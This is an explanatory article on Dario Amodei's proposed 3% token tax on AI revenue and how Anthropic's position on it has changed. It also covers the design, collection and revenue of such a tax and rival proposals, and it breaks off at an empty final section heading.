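# Dario Amodei's token tax proposal and whether taxing AI solves labor displacement

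## What Amodei proposed and how his position has changed

A token tax is a tax on the paid use of AI models. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model reads and writes, and AI companies often bill customers by the token. Supporters see the tax as a way to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI took over paid work, and to share some of AI companies' gains with people who lose jobs or wages. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested a widely cited version in which about 3% of the revenue from each paid use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He and Anthropic have published a good deal on taxing AI since then, but the 3% figure doesn't appear in any of their main statements from that period.

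### The May 2025 interview

The suggestion appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on May 28, 2025, the week after Anthropic released Claude 4. In the interview, Amodei mainly warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He described one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the government balances its budget and a fifth of people have no job. There would be plenty of money in that future, but distributing it would be difficult.

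The token tax appeared late in the article, among ideas worth debating if Amodei's worst fears came true. The others ranged from job retraining to better briefings for members of Congress. Each time a customer's use of a model earned an AI company money, the government would take "perhaps 3%" of that money and redistribute it "in some way". Amodei said the tax was obviously not in his economic interest, but he thought it "would be a reasonable solution to the problem". He also expected any response to involve taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

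Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. The wording is Axios's, not a quotation from Amodei, though later accounts can easily confuse the two.

He left nearly all of the design open, including which firms count as AI companies, whether sales to other businesses would be taxed, and who receives the money. Bloomberg Government's 2026 article *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* names Amodei among those who have proposed a token tax and calls most plans for taxing AI "high-level and undetailed", a description that fits his.

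### What 3% of a bill means

A model breaks text into tokens before processing it. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, so 1,000 tokens come to roughly 750 words of English. Businesses that connect their software to a model usually pay by the token, at one price for the tokens they send and a higher price for the tokens the model writes. Individuals more often pay a flat monthly subscription, and their bills don't show the tokens they use.

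Suppose an AI company charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A customer who sends 10 million tokens and gets back 2 million owes $50 for each, or $100 total. Under a 3% revenue tax, the company pays $3 in tax and keeps $97. To keep the full $100, it would have to raise the bill to $103.09. How much of the tax customers end up paying depends on competition and on how easily they can do without the service. If every AI company owes the same 3%, no untaxed rival can undercut those that raise their prices, and customers would probably pay much of the tax. It would then cost Anthropic less than Amodei's remark about his economic interest suggests, though customers may also buy less at higher prices.

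A tax on the tokens themselves, at 25 cents per million, also brings in $3 on the same 12 million tokens. But AI prices tend to fall, and the revenue tax brings in less as they do. If the company halves its prices, the same work costs the customer $50 and the revenue tax yields $1.50. The per-token tax still yields $3, which is now 6% of the bill.

A tax on profit depends on the company's costs. If the company spent $90 to earn the $100, a 3% profit tax takes 30 cents, and if it spent $110, the tax takes nothing. When Amodei spoke, a profit tax would have collected little or nothing from Anthropic and most other companies that only build AI models, whereas a revenue tax collects from the first sale. As late as January 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described these companies as hugely unprofitable. The difference between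 the two taxes has since narrowed, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public, found the company profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Strictly speaking, Amodei's "token tax" is a revenue tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an AI revenue tax, a token tax and a windfall profits tax as three separate options. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any usage-based surcharge applied at the point of sale to inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The surcharge can be based on the number of tokens, their price or the revenue they bring in, so Amodei's 3% tax is a token tax under this definition.

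### From a rate to a list of options

On October 14, 2025, Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a collection of nine policy ideas from economists and other outside experts. The company grouped the ideas by how badly AI might disrupt the job market. The sixth idea, taxes on computing power or token generation, is in the middle group, which is for a scenario where wages measurably decline and large portions of the workforce lose jobs.

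The idea came from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia. They suggest that a token tax on end users may suit an economy in which humans still do most of the consumption, while a tax on computing power and other hardware may work better if AI systems themselves become major consumers of resources. Anthropic wrote that taxes of this kind "deserve serious study, even though they would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability". It also warned that the nine ideas in its post did not necessarily represent its own positions, so the company had not adopted its chief executive's suggestion. The post contains no rate for a token tax.

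Anthropic did mention a purpose that was missing from the interview. It noted that governments might consider taxing automation to offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers. A tax with that purpose is meant to change what employers do, even if it also raises money.

In his next long statement, the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs and defended it at length. He argued that past technologies took over a small part of what people can do, and workers moved to the rest. AI covers a much wider range of mental work, so a graduate who cannot find a first job in finance may not find one in consulting or law either. He also argued that AI companies look for the gaps in each model and train the next one to fill them, and those gaps are where human work has usually survived. He conceded a good deal to critics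 who expect slow adoption, and said this was why his forecast allowed up to five years. He added that he had never meant AI was already displacing workers on this scale.

Taxation was the last of five responses in that essay, after better data, steering business customers toward doing more with the same staff, companies' care for their own employees, and philanthropy. Amodei called for progressive taxation, in which the rate rises with income or wealth, and wrote that the tax "could be general or could be targeted against AI companies in particular". He gave no rate and did not mention tokens. A flat 3% of revenue is not progressive, because a struggling start-up and a giant would pay the same share. The essay therefore suggests a different kind of tax, though it does not rule out the earlier one. Kahn reported that Amodei was aiming at AI companies' outsize profits, which is more specific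 than the essay. Amodei said he opposed badly designed taxes, and he told billionaires they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they refused to support a good one.

In the essay, Amodei also imagined AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build applications on AI together earning about $3 trillion a year. Three percent of that would be $90 billion a year, compared with Axios's "trillions".

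### The June 2026 framework

In June 2026 Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released an accompanying policy plan. He wrote that a response to job loss has to provide for people economically and also leave them room to find meaning, purpose and agency. He considered the second need more important and thought that policy could not meet it directly, but could give people more time "by slowing down job loss and providing economically for those likely to be affected".

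To slow job loss, he suggested incentives for employment, such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He mentioned taxes on AI companies only as a way to fund income support. If displacement turns out to be large and permanently lowers the demand for labor, a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone) "could be financed through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". He again proposed no rate and no token tax.

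Some of the coverage stated the proposal more strongly than Amodei did. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened with Amodei calling on governments to tax AI companies and gave his condition later in the article. Fortune's headline, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026), omitted the condition.

Anthropic's plan is even more cautious. Its Economic Policy Framework (2026) sorts possible US policies into three tiers by unemployment rate.

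| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures | Levy on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers, training grants | None |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits, rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement | None |
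| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new sources of revenue, public investment in care, teaching and similar work | A candidate, measured by tokens, compute or revenue |

Anthropic's case for new revenue in the top tier rests on the fact that effective tax rates are much higher on labor than on capital. If AI moves national income from workers to the owners of capital, tax revenue will shrink as a share of a growing economy while the cost of income support rises. Levies on AI use are one possible remedy, along with higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes and taxes on the digital sector. The company wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario", but also that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

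Between October and June, the token tax moved from the middle scenario to the most extreme one. The two scales do not match exactly, since Anthropic attached no unemployment rate to its October scenarios. The interview allows a firmer comparison, because Amodei raised the 3% idea alongside a forecast of 10–20% unemployment. At 10%, the framework contains no levy on AI use. Whether 20% would be enough depends on which historical peak Anthropic had in mind, which it did not name. The upper half of Amodei's range would qualify if the peak was April 2020, when US unemployment came close to 15%, but none of it would if the peak was 1933, when the rate reached about 25%.

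This can fairly be called a retreat from the interview. The rate is gone, the trigger is higher, and the "reasonable solution" is now one item on a list that the company declines to endorse. In Amodei's defense, the idea was always conditional, and a remark to reporters carries less weight than a plan a company has to stand behind. Anthropic also designed the framework for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, which is a reason to say less about the extreme case. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic explains in these documents why the rate was dropped, so any motive would be a guess.

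By contrast, Anthropic became more definite about managing the pace of job loss. If disruption reaches Tier 2 and outruns the economy's ability to adapt, the company would support government regulation and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers. It insisted that such rules apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page that shares its title with Amodei's essay, also lists $200 million of the company's own money for research on promising policies and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers. Both commitments are voluntary, and the company chooses what they fund.

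Amodei's June position appears to stand. When Fortune (2026) covered a token tax bill in Congress in September, it still cited the 3% figure as his, and reported that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10%. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from Anthropic's October filing cover matters such as the founders' control, the company's finances and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, but not a tax on AI use. This omission is weak evidence either way, since companies write such filings for investors.

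### Three aims for the tax

Amodei's statements give three aims for judging a token tax. The most obvious is to replace the wages people lose, so the tax has to raise enough money to do that for as long as the jobs stay gone.

Amodei also wants policy to gain time by slowing the job loss itself. A tax on AI use could help only if it made AI expensive enough that some employers kept workers longer. In his June essay, he relies on employment incentives to slow job losses, but the October list shows that Anthropic knew of the argument for using taxes.

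The remaining aim is to preserve people's bargaining power, meaning their ability to win concessions from a state or employer that would lose something by refusing. In the Axios interview, Amodei said that democracy's balance of power "is premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that without that leverage "things become kind of scary". He also worried in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working once the economy can run without most of the population.

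A payment does not obviously fix this, because the state loses nothing when someone who lives on a share of AI revenue stops working. Amodei was more hopeful. He wrote that government measures such as progressive taxation, together with a revival of philanthropy, could address job displacement and the concentration of economic power at the same time, but he explained how in only a few lines.

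## What a token tax would charge for and how it would be collected

Amodei's proposed 3% tax was a share of revenue, but a government could also tax the number of tokens, their price, or the computing power used to produce them. Taxing price and taxing revenue would be the same for a company that bills only by the token, but would differ for one that sells subscriptions, relies on advertising, or includes AI in a larger product.

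### What to measure

Taxing tokens is attractive because companies already count them. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies track usage to bill their largest customers. A token tax could also cover free chatbots, which process tokens even though their users pay nothing.

Unlike a gallon or a kilowatt-hour, a token varies in size. Each model has a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Irwin and colleagues note that the same sentence produces different token counts in different models and languages. If a sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 20 in Burmese, a flat charge per token makes the Burmese speaker pay twice as much for the same help.

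A flat charge also raises the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. At 25 cents per million tokens, it adds 1% to output that sells for $25 per million and 50% to output that sells for 50 cents. The rate is also easy to get badly wrong. Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, as Bloomberg Government reported, but he didn't say what fraction. If the unit is a token, a thousandth of a cent comes to $10 per million tokens, and a tenth of a cent comes to $1,000, or 40 times the price of the expensive output.

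AI companies also control how text is divided into tokens, so a company that redesigned its tokenizer to pack more text into each token would owe less tax for the same work. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to define a token, and that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base.

Taxing a percentage of the price avoids most of these problems. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage markup on the tokens a company bills for. If the company doubles both the size of its tokens and their price, the tax doesn't change. A percentage tax on all AI revenue would also cover subscriptions. Neither tax reaches AI that nobody pays for directly, and both raise less money as prices fall.

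Computing power is probably the easiest base to observe from outside, because chips are physical objects. Irwin and colleagues concede that a tax on floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs, may be easier to audit than a token tax, but they object that it tracks the value of the work poorly. If engineers halve the number of operations a model needs to write the code for a website, the compute tax halves too, even though the code displaces just as much paid work. They argue that a token tax would stay constant. That is true of a flat charge per token, but not of the percentage markup they propose, which shrinks if the company passes its savings on to customers. They would also accept combining the two taxes.

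### Whose use to tax

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) develops the reasoning behind a token tax on end users first and a compute tax later, an idea that Anthropic listed in October 2025. In the paper's Stage 1, AI does much of the work but people are still the main consumers. Stage 2 begins when AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources.

Taxes on wages lose their power during Stage 1. In the model, the most a government can collect from labor taxes, as a share of national output, is

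(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output. If α rises to 0.9, it drops below 10%. People still spend money, however, so Korinek and Lockwood make consumption taxes the main source of revenue. A token tax has a place in Stage 1 if it covers only final use, meaning use by a consumer and not by a business making something else. Governments could collect it through an existing sales tax or value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay on their purchases and then reclaim.

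The case for exempting businesses comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Suppose a law firm can check a home buyer's paperwork with AI for $100 or with a paralegal for $102. A 3% tax raises the cost of AI to $103, so the firm uses the paralegal. The work then uses $102 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxes the home buyer's final bill instead, the firm still uses AI and the government collects revenue.

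Taxes on business inputs can also accumulate from one sale to the next. Suppose a model company sells $50 of access to a software firm, which builds it into an AI service and sells that for $100. A 3% tax on both sales comes to $4.50, while a company that makes both the model and the service owes only $3. Without a credit for tax already paid, the tax favors large companies that do everything in-house.

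But anyone worried about the paralegal's job would see the firm's switch as a reason to have the tax. Exempting business use would exempt much of the AI use that replaces workers. A retailer that replaces 500 customer-service staff with AI agents would owe nothing, while a student with a chatbot subscription would pay every month. A general consumption tax would eventually tax the retailer's savings, when its customers or shareholders spend them. A token tax on final use would mostly miss those savings, because most of the money would be spent on things other than AI services.

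The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a token tax with a business exemption is just an ordinary sales tax or VAT on consumer AI. Steyer's campaign, by contrast, told Bloomberg Government that his tax would cover "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". His version would reach employers, but it would also cause the waste that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid.

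Irwin and colleagues adopt the business exemption, but it fits poorly with their description of the token tax as a kind of robot tax. A robot tax is supposed to remove an employer's tax incentive to choose machines over people, and a tax that employers don't pay on their own AI use cannot do that. Korinek and Lockwood are more consistent because they defend the exemption as a way to raise revenue efficiently and treat taxes that steer technology toward helping workers as a separate question.

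According to the Brookings Institution's page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input into the analysis and no right to review its recommendations. The business exemption would suit Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, but the argument for it is decades older than the company.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend compute taxes mainly for Stage 2. Until then, a tax on chips and data centers would discourage investment that people benefit from. In an article for Brookings, they compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. In Stage 2, taxes on human spending would miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly.

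They model this as a harvesting problem. An AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and people live entirely on the taxes the government collects from it. A higher rate gives people more today but slows the growth of the capital they will depend on later. In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. In one of their examples, where people are less willing to accept uneven consumption over time and AI capital is highly productive, the best rate rises to about 11%. The model assumes that the government can still collect taxes from an AI entity that controls all the capital, and doing so may be the hardest part.

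### Collection and avoidance

A revenue tax needs few new collection methods. The AI company adds up its taxable sales and pays a percentage of the total, and auditors compare its records with its customers' invoices. A business exemption adds some work because sellers have to know which buyers qualify. This can be unclear, since a freelance translator might use one subscription both for client work and for planning a holiday.

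Tokens are harder to verify because outsiders see a model's answers but not how it produced them. Irwin and colleagues imagine a company that overcharges its customers and underreports its tokens to the tax office. It could split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sold, or hide the reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers. They propose that the cloud companies whose data centers run the models act as tax auditors, using up to three kinds of checks.

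The auditor would start with a black-box check, which doesn't require access to the model's inner workings. Cloud companies already record how much computing power a customer uses and whether it goes to training or to answering requests. They would also log tokens, and the tax office would compare those logs with the AI company's own report.

If that fails, the auditor applies a standard rate based on the average number of tokens each type of model uses per request, with separate rates for different languages. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which has used standard values to tax oil companies. But AI use is much less uniform than oil. A request may be a short question or a task that keeps an agent working for hours, so an average could badly overcharge some companies and undercharge others.

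The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the law requires the company to show outside auditors how the model generates its output. This establishes the token count but exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that black-box checks and standard rates are both unsolved problems, so the white-box audit is the only method they consider workable for now. Their comparison of robot taxes still rates the token tax as highly auditable, which is generous. When one company both builds the models and runs the data centers, as Google does, there is also no independent auditor. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to the combined company, so it would be checking itself.

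A token tax would also be hard to collect on models that companies run on their own machines. A business can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and use it without buying tokens, so there is no bill to tax and no cloud company to check its use. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips and on hardware that can report how its owner uses it, but this would be a large surveillance system to build just to collect a sales tax. If business use is exempt, most of this activity would be untaxed anyway. The gap matters mainly if the tax covers employers, because it would push them toward models they can run themselves.

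Foreign sellers are easier to tax in principle, because the tax can depend on where the customer is. Greece could tax tokens billed to a Greek user even if the model runs in Virginia, and the AI company would gain nothing by moving its servers. Irwin and colleagues value this because most countries have no leading AI company of their own. Politics is a bigger obstacle. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs because many of the affected companies were American. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition could resist such pressure better than a single country, and point to the data protection and AI laws the European Union passed despite US opposition.

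They also cite research showing that inventive companies tend to move to places with lower taxes. To limit the harm to innovation, they would exempt smaller AI companies and phase the tax in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. Basing the tax on the customer's location would already reduce the incentive to move, since a company would owe the same amount wherever it had its headquarters. The tax could still reduce sales, and therefore the return on building better models.

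AI sold inside other products is hard to tax even when every company is honest. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller has to decide how much of the $30 counts as AI revenue, and a lower figure means less tax.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced a bill on August 6, 2026 that deals with some of these cases. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, or H.R. 10044, would put an annual tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on). PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, describes two calculations, and the company pays whichever comes out higher:

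- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
- 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

The token calculation uses a percentage of the tokens' value, so it avoids most of the trouble with flat charges. It exceeds the revenue calculation only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services and its tokens have the same market value. It owes $3 million under the revenue calculation. If it folds the AI into other software and reports only $40 million of AI revenue, the revenue calculation falls to $1.2 million, so the company pays the $2 million due under the token calculation. The rule limits the savings from bundling but doesn't eliminate them, and tax officials would still have to value the tokens.

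In a *New York Times* interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher amount stops companies from gaming the system by redefining a token.

The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and a formula raises both rates as unemployment climbs above that, without a new vote in Congress. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. U-4 doesn't distinguish between causes of unemployment, so a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI just as mass automation would, though the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Workers who move from good jobs to worse ones would not affect the rates.

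The tax also covers sales to businesses. When the New York Times interviewer said that many economists consider this less efficient than raising corporate taxes, Casar replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. If he is right, the revenue might arrive when people need it, but that doesn't make the tax more efficient. AI use can also grow quickly without unemployment rising.

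According to Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule targets the use that a business exemption would leave untaxed. It also requires officials to establish why a company installed a model, and an employer could say it wanted better service and didn't replace the people who left.

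All revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration within the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, meaning at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the fund each year could go to job training. Casar chose jobs over cash payments because he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic".

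The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the bill. By late August it had three cosponsors, all Democrats, and the House had not voted on it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

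### Rival designs and the case against a special tax

In his October 2026 survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali sorts 34 options partly by who pays and recommends no single approach. Earlier, in the press release announcing Casar's bill, he had praised its jobs program.

One option is an electricity tax on data centers. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed one in August, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Electricity meters are far easier to audit than token counts, and the tax would cover AI that a company runs in its own large data center. But it would also apply to video streaming and file storage, and it would not cover models that serve American customers from abroad.

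Ramzanali also lists a layoff tax, which employers would pay. It targets job loss directly and needs no definition of a token. But a company can also shrink its workforce without layoffs, by not hiring, which is how many entry-level jobs would disappear. US employers already face a similar incentive, because their unemployment insurance taxes depend partly on their past layoffs. Muresianu argues in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that these rules make employers reluctant to hire. Muresianu wrote the article for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors broad taxes with low rates.

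Muresianu opposes any special tax on AI. He says that slower adoption of technology has held back growth in Europe and Japan, and he would rely on the corporate income tax and a new US VAT. He also rejects the claim that the tax code favors automation, because companies can deduct wages in full but have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. His argument holds for the income tax, but employers also pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and none on AI subscriptions. On $100 of work, the payroll tax adds $7.65 if a worker does it, while a 3% token tax would add at most $3 if AI does it. Congress could also narrow that gap by cutting payroll taxes instead of creating a new tax.

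According to a Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026), the early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on specific goods because collecting money at ports and distilleries was easier than collecting it from every person and business. As the economy modernized, governments could tax income and consumption more broadly, and the commentary describes a tax on tokens or compute as a step backward.

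The economists Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel also prefer broad taxes but would use them to collect more from capital. They argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that most of AI's gains will probably go to the owners of capital, whose income the government taxes more lightly than wages. They suggest raising taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, and ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains from before they inherited. These taxes would reach AI profits without anyone having to define AI, but they may be no easier to pass than a token tax. Holtz-Eakin, who sees no need for new AI taxes, told Bloomberg Government that Congress won't raise the capital gains tax either.

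## How much it would raise and whether it would slow job loss

At current sales, a 3% tax on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $4 billion a year, enough to pay 10 million displaced workers about $33 a month each. It would raise far more if AI took over much of the economy. But AI is often much cheaper than the labor it replaces, so the government would collect 3% of a small AI bill and lose the taxes on a much larger wage. When AI is that cheap, the tax would also give employers almost no reason to keep workers.

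### What 3% would raise

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). A 3% tax on their combined $131 billion would raise about $3.9 billion a year, with $1.5 billion from OpenAI and $2.4 billion from Anthropic.

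These figures are projections. An annualized figure usually extends revenue from a short period, such as a month, over a full year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines subscription income with a forecast of customer usage. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's actual revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. Four such quarters would raise about $2 billion in tax. The totals also include revenue from foreign customers, which a US tax based on the customer's location would miss.

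On the other hand, the $131 billion leaves out Google, Microsoft, Amazon and every other seller of AI. They sell much of their AI as part of larger products, so a reliable industry total is hard to find. If they sold twice as much AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the tax would raise about $12 billion.

Paying $1,000 a month to 10 million displaced workers would cost $120 billion a year. A 3% tax would raise that much from $4 trillion of annual revenue, about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now bring in. Raising $1 trillion a year would take about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. The comparison is loose because GDP counts only final output, while a revenue tax can apply to several sales in the production of one product.

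| Annual AI revenue | Tax at 3% | Tax at 10% | Tax at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $131 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic now) | $3.9 billion | $13 billion | $39 billion |
| $3 trillion (the total Amodei imagined in January 2026) | $90 billion | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| $33 trillion (about US GDP) | $1 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

Axios's "trillions" is therefore implausible as a yearly sum. It is more plausible as a ten-year total, but even Amodei's figure of $3 trillion a year in revenue would produce only $900 billion in tax over a decade. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue instead doubled every year, the tax would raise a total of $2 trillion over nine years, but their revenue in the ninth year would have to match the current GDP of the United States.

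A higher rate raises more money in the table, but those figures are based on customers buying as much as they do now. Under a 30% revenue tax, a company would have to raise its prices by 43% to keep the same amount per sale. If usage then fell by half, the tax would bring in $28 billion instead of the $39 billion calculated from today's $131 billion in revenue.

Falling prices also reduce how much a revenue tax would raise. Businesses paid about $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, according to data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, cited in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026). After that drop, usage has to grow by 69% for the tax to raise the same amount.

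### The revenue that job losses would take away

Korinek and Lockwood's calculation of the most that labor taxes could raise shows how large the shortfall in public budgets could become. If ε, the response of work to taxes, stays at 0.5, that maximum falls from 46% of output to under 10% as capital's share of income rises from 40% to 90%. Over the same range, the revenue-maximizing tax rate on labor rises from 77% to 95%. Even at that rate, the government would collect little because wages would be a small part of the economy.

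US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP, according to Korinek and Lockwood. With the same ε, labor taxes alone could no longer raise that much once capital's share passed about 71%. This calculation gives the most a government could collect and assumes a fixed capital stock, so it doesn't predict how much revenue the United States would lose.

A token tax would probably replace little of the tax revenue lost when AI takes over people's work. Suppose a task costs an employer $50 if a person does it and $5 if AI does. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) puts taxes at about a third of the cost of employing someone across the rich countries of the OECD. At that rate, the government collects about $17 when a person does the task, while a 3% token tax collects 15 cents when AI does it. The employer also saves $45, which the token tax doesn't apply to. If the government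 eventually collects a fifth of those savings through other taxes, it gets another $9, which is nearly all of the replacement revenue.

Job losses alone don't guarantee a large tax base. If 10 million workers each cost their employers $60,000 a year, the total is $600 billion. If AI does their work for a tenth as much, AI companies earn $60 billion and a 3% tax raises $1.8 billion, or $15 a month for each displaced worker. The tax could raise much more if AI companies charged higher prices or if AI did far more work than people did before.

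Economic growth might fill some of the gap without a new tax. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told NPR that if AI spreads quickly, the extra tax revenue from growth could let governments help displaced workers on a scale "unimaginable today". The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows GDP growing at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation. A year at that pace would add about $2 trillion to an economy of roughly $32 trillion, and if governments took 25% of the increase, they would collect $500 billion. Part of the increase is inflation, and the governments' share will shrink if the growth goes to lightly taxed capital. Still, even a modest change in how governments tax ordinary growth would raise more than Amodei's 3% tax.

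### Whether the tax would slow job loss

For the employer with the $50 task, a 3% tax raises the price of AI from $5 to $5.15, so switching still saves $44.85. To make the two options cost the same, the government would have to add $45 to the $5 price, a tax of 900%.

A small tax matters more when AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker, but AI doesn't stay in that range for long if its price keeps falling. The tax delays the switch to AI by the time AI takes to become 3% cheaper, which is less than two weeks at the pace in Ramp's data. A tax that doubled the price of AI would delay the switch by about seven months. The true effect may be smaller, since part of the fall in Ramp's average comes from businesses choosing cheaper models, and a token tax wouldn't raise what employers spend on installing AI and checking its work.

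Supporters can reply that payroll taxes already favor machines, so a tax on AI would only offset that advantage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the lost payroll tax would have paid for retirement and health programs that displaced workers may need. It presents a payroll tax as the most natural remedy and a tax on companies' AI use as an alternative that would put a small price on replacing labor. Other tax rules can also favor equipment. Korinek and Lockwood note that a company's effective tax rate on an investment can fall below zero when it borrows to invest, deducts the interest and writes off the equipment faster than it wears out.

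This bias is real but much smaller than the price gap in the example. If the $50 includes the employer's 7.65% payroll tax, the tax accounts for about $3.55. Without it, the worker would cost $46.45, still nine times as much as AI. Applying the same 7.65% to AI would add 38 cents. Equal tax rates would be fairer and might save some jobs where the choice is close, but they would not stop employers from replacing people with AI that costs a tenth as much.

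A tax might do more by changing which technologies companies develop. Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz argue this in a 2025 paper that Korinek and Lockwood summarize. A company that builds software to replace bookkeepers considers its own profit but not the lower wages of bookkeepers everywhere. If the government could compensate the bookkeepers at little cost, it could let the company proceed and redistribute some of the gains. When redistribution is costly, the government may do better to tax technology that replaces workers and encourage technology that makes them more productive, even if the economy produces somewhat less. Korinek and Lockwood think similar reasoning applies to taxes on tokens and compute.

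A flat token tax is a crude way to steer AI development away from replacing workers. A bookkeeper who uses AI to check her own figures pays the same rate as a company that uses it to replace her. The government would have to charge more for the second use, but the two may involve the same model and the same kind of request. Exempting business use would remove the incentive.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology toward helping workers becomes ineffective once labor has lost most of its value, because there is little left for the technology to complement. Korinek and Lockwood therefore list steering among the measures for the period before AI displaces most labor. Anthropic's framework considers levies on AI use only when unemployment exceeds historical peaks, which may be too late to steer technology this way. Even after labor has lost most of its value, technology policy could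 still help by making the things people buy cheaper.

### Who would pay

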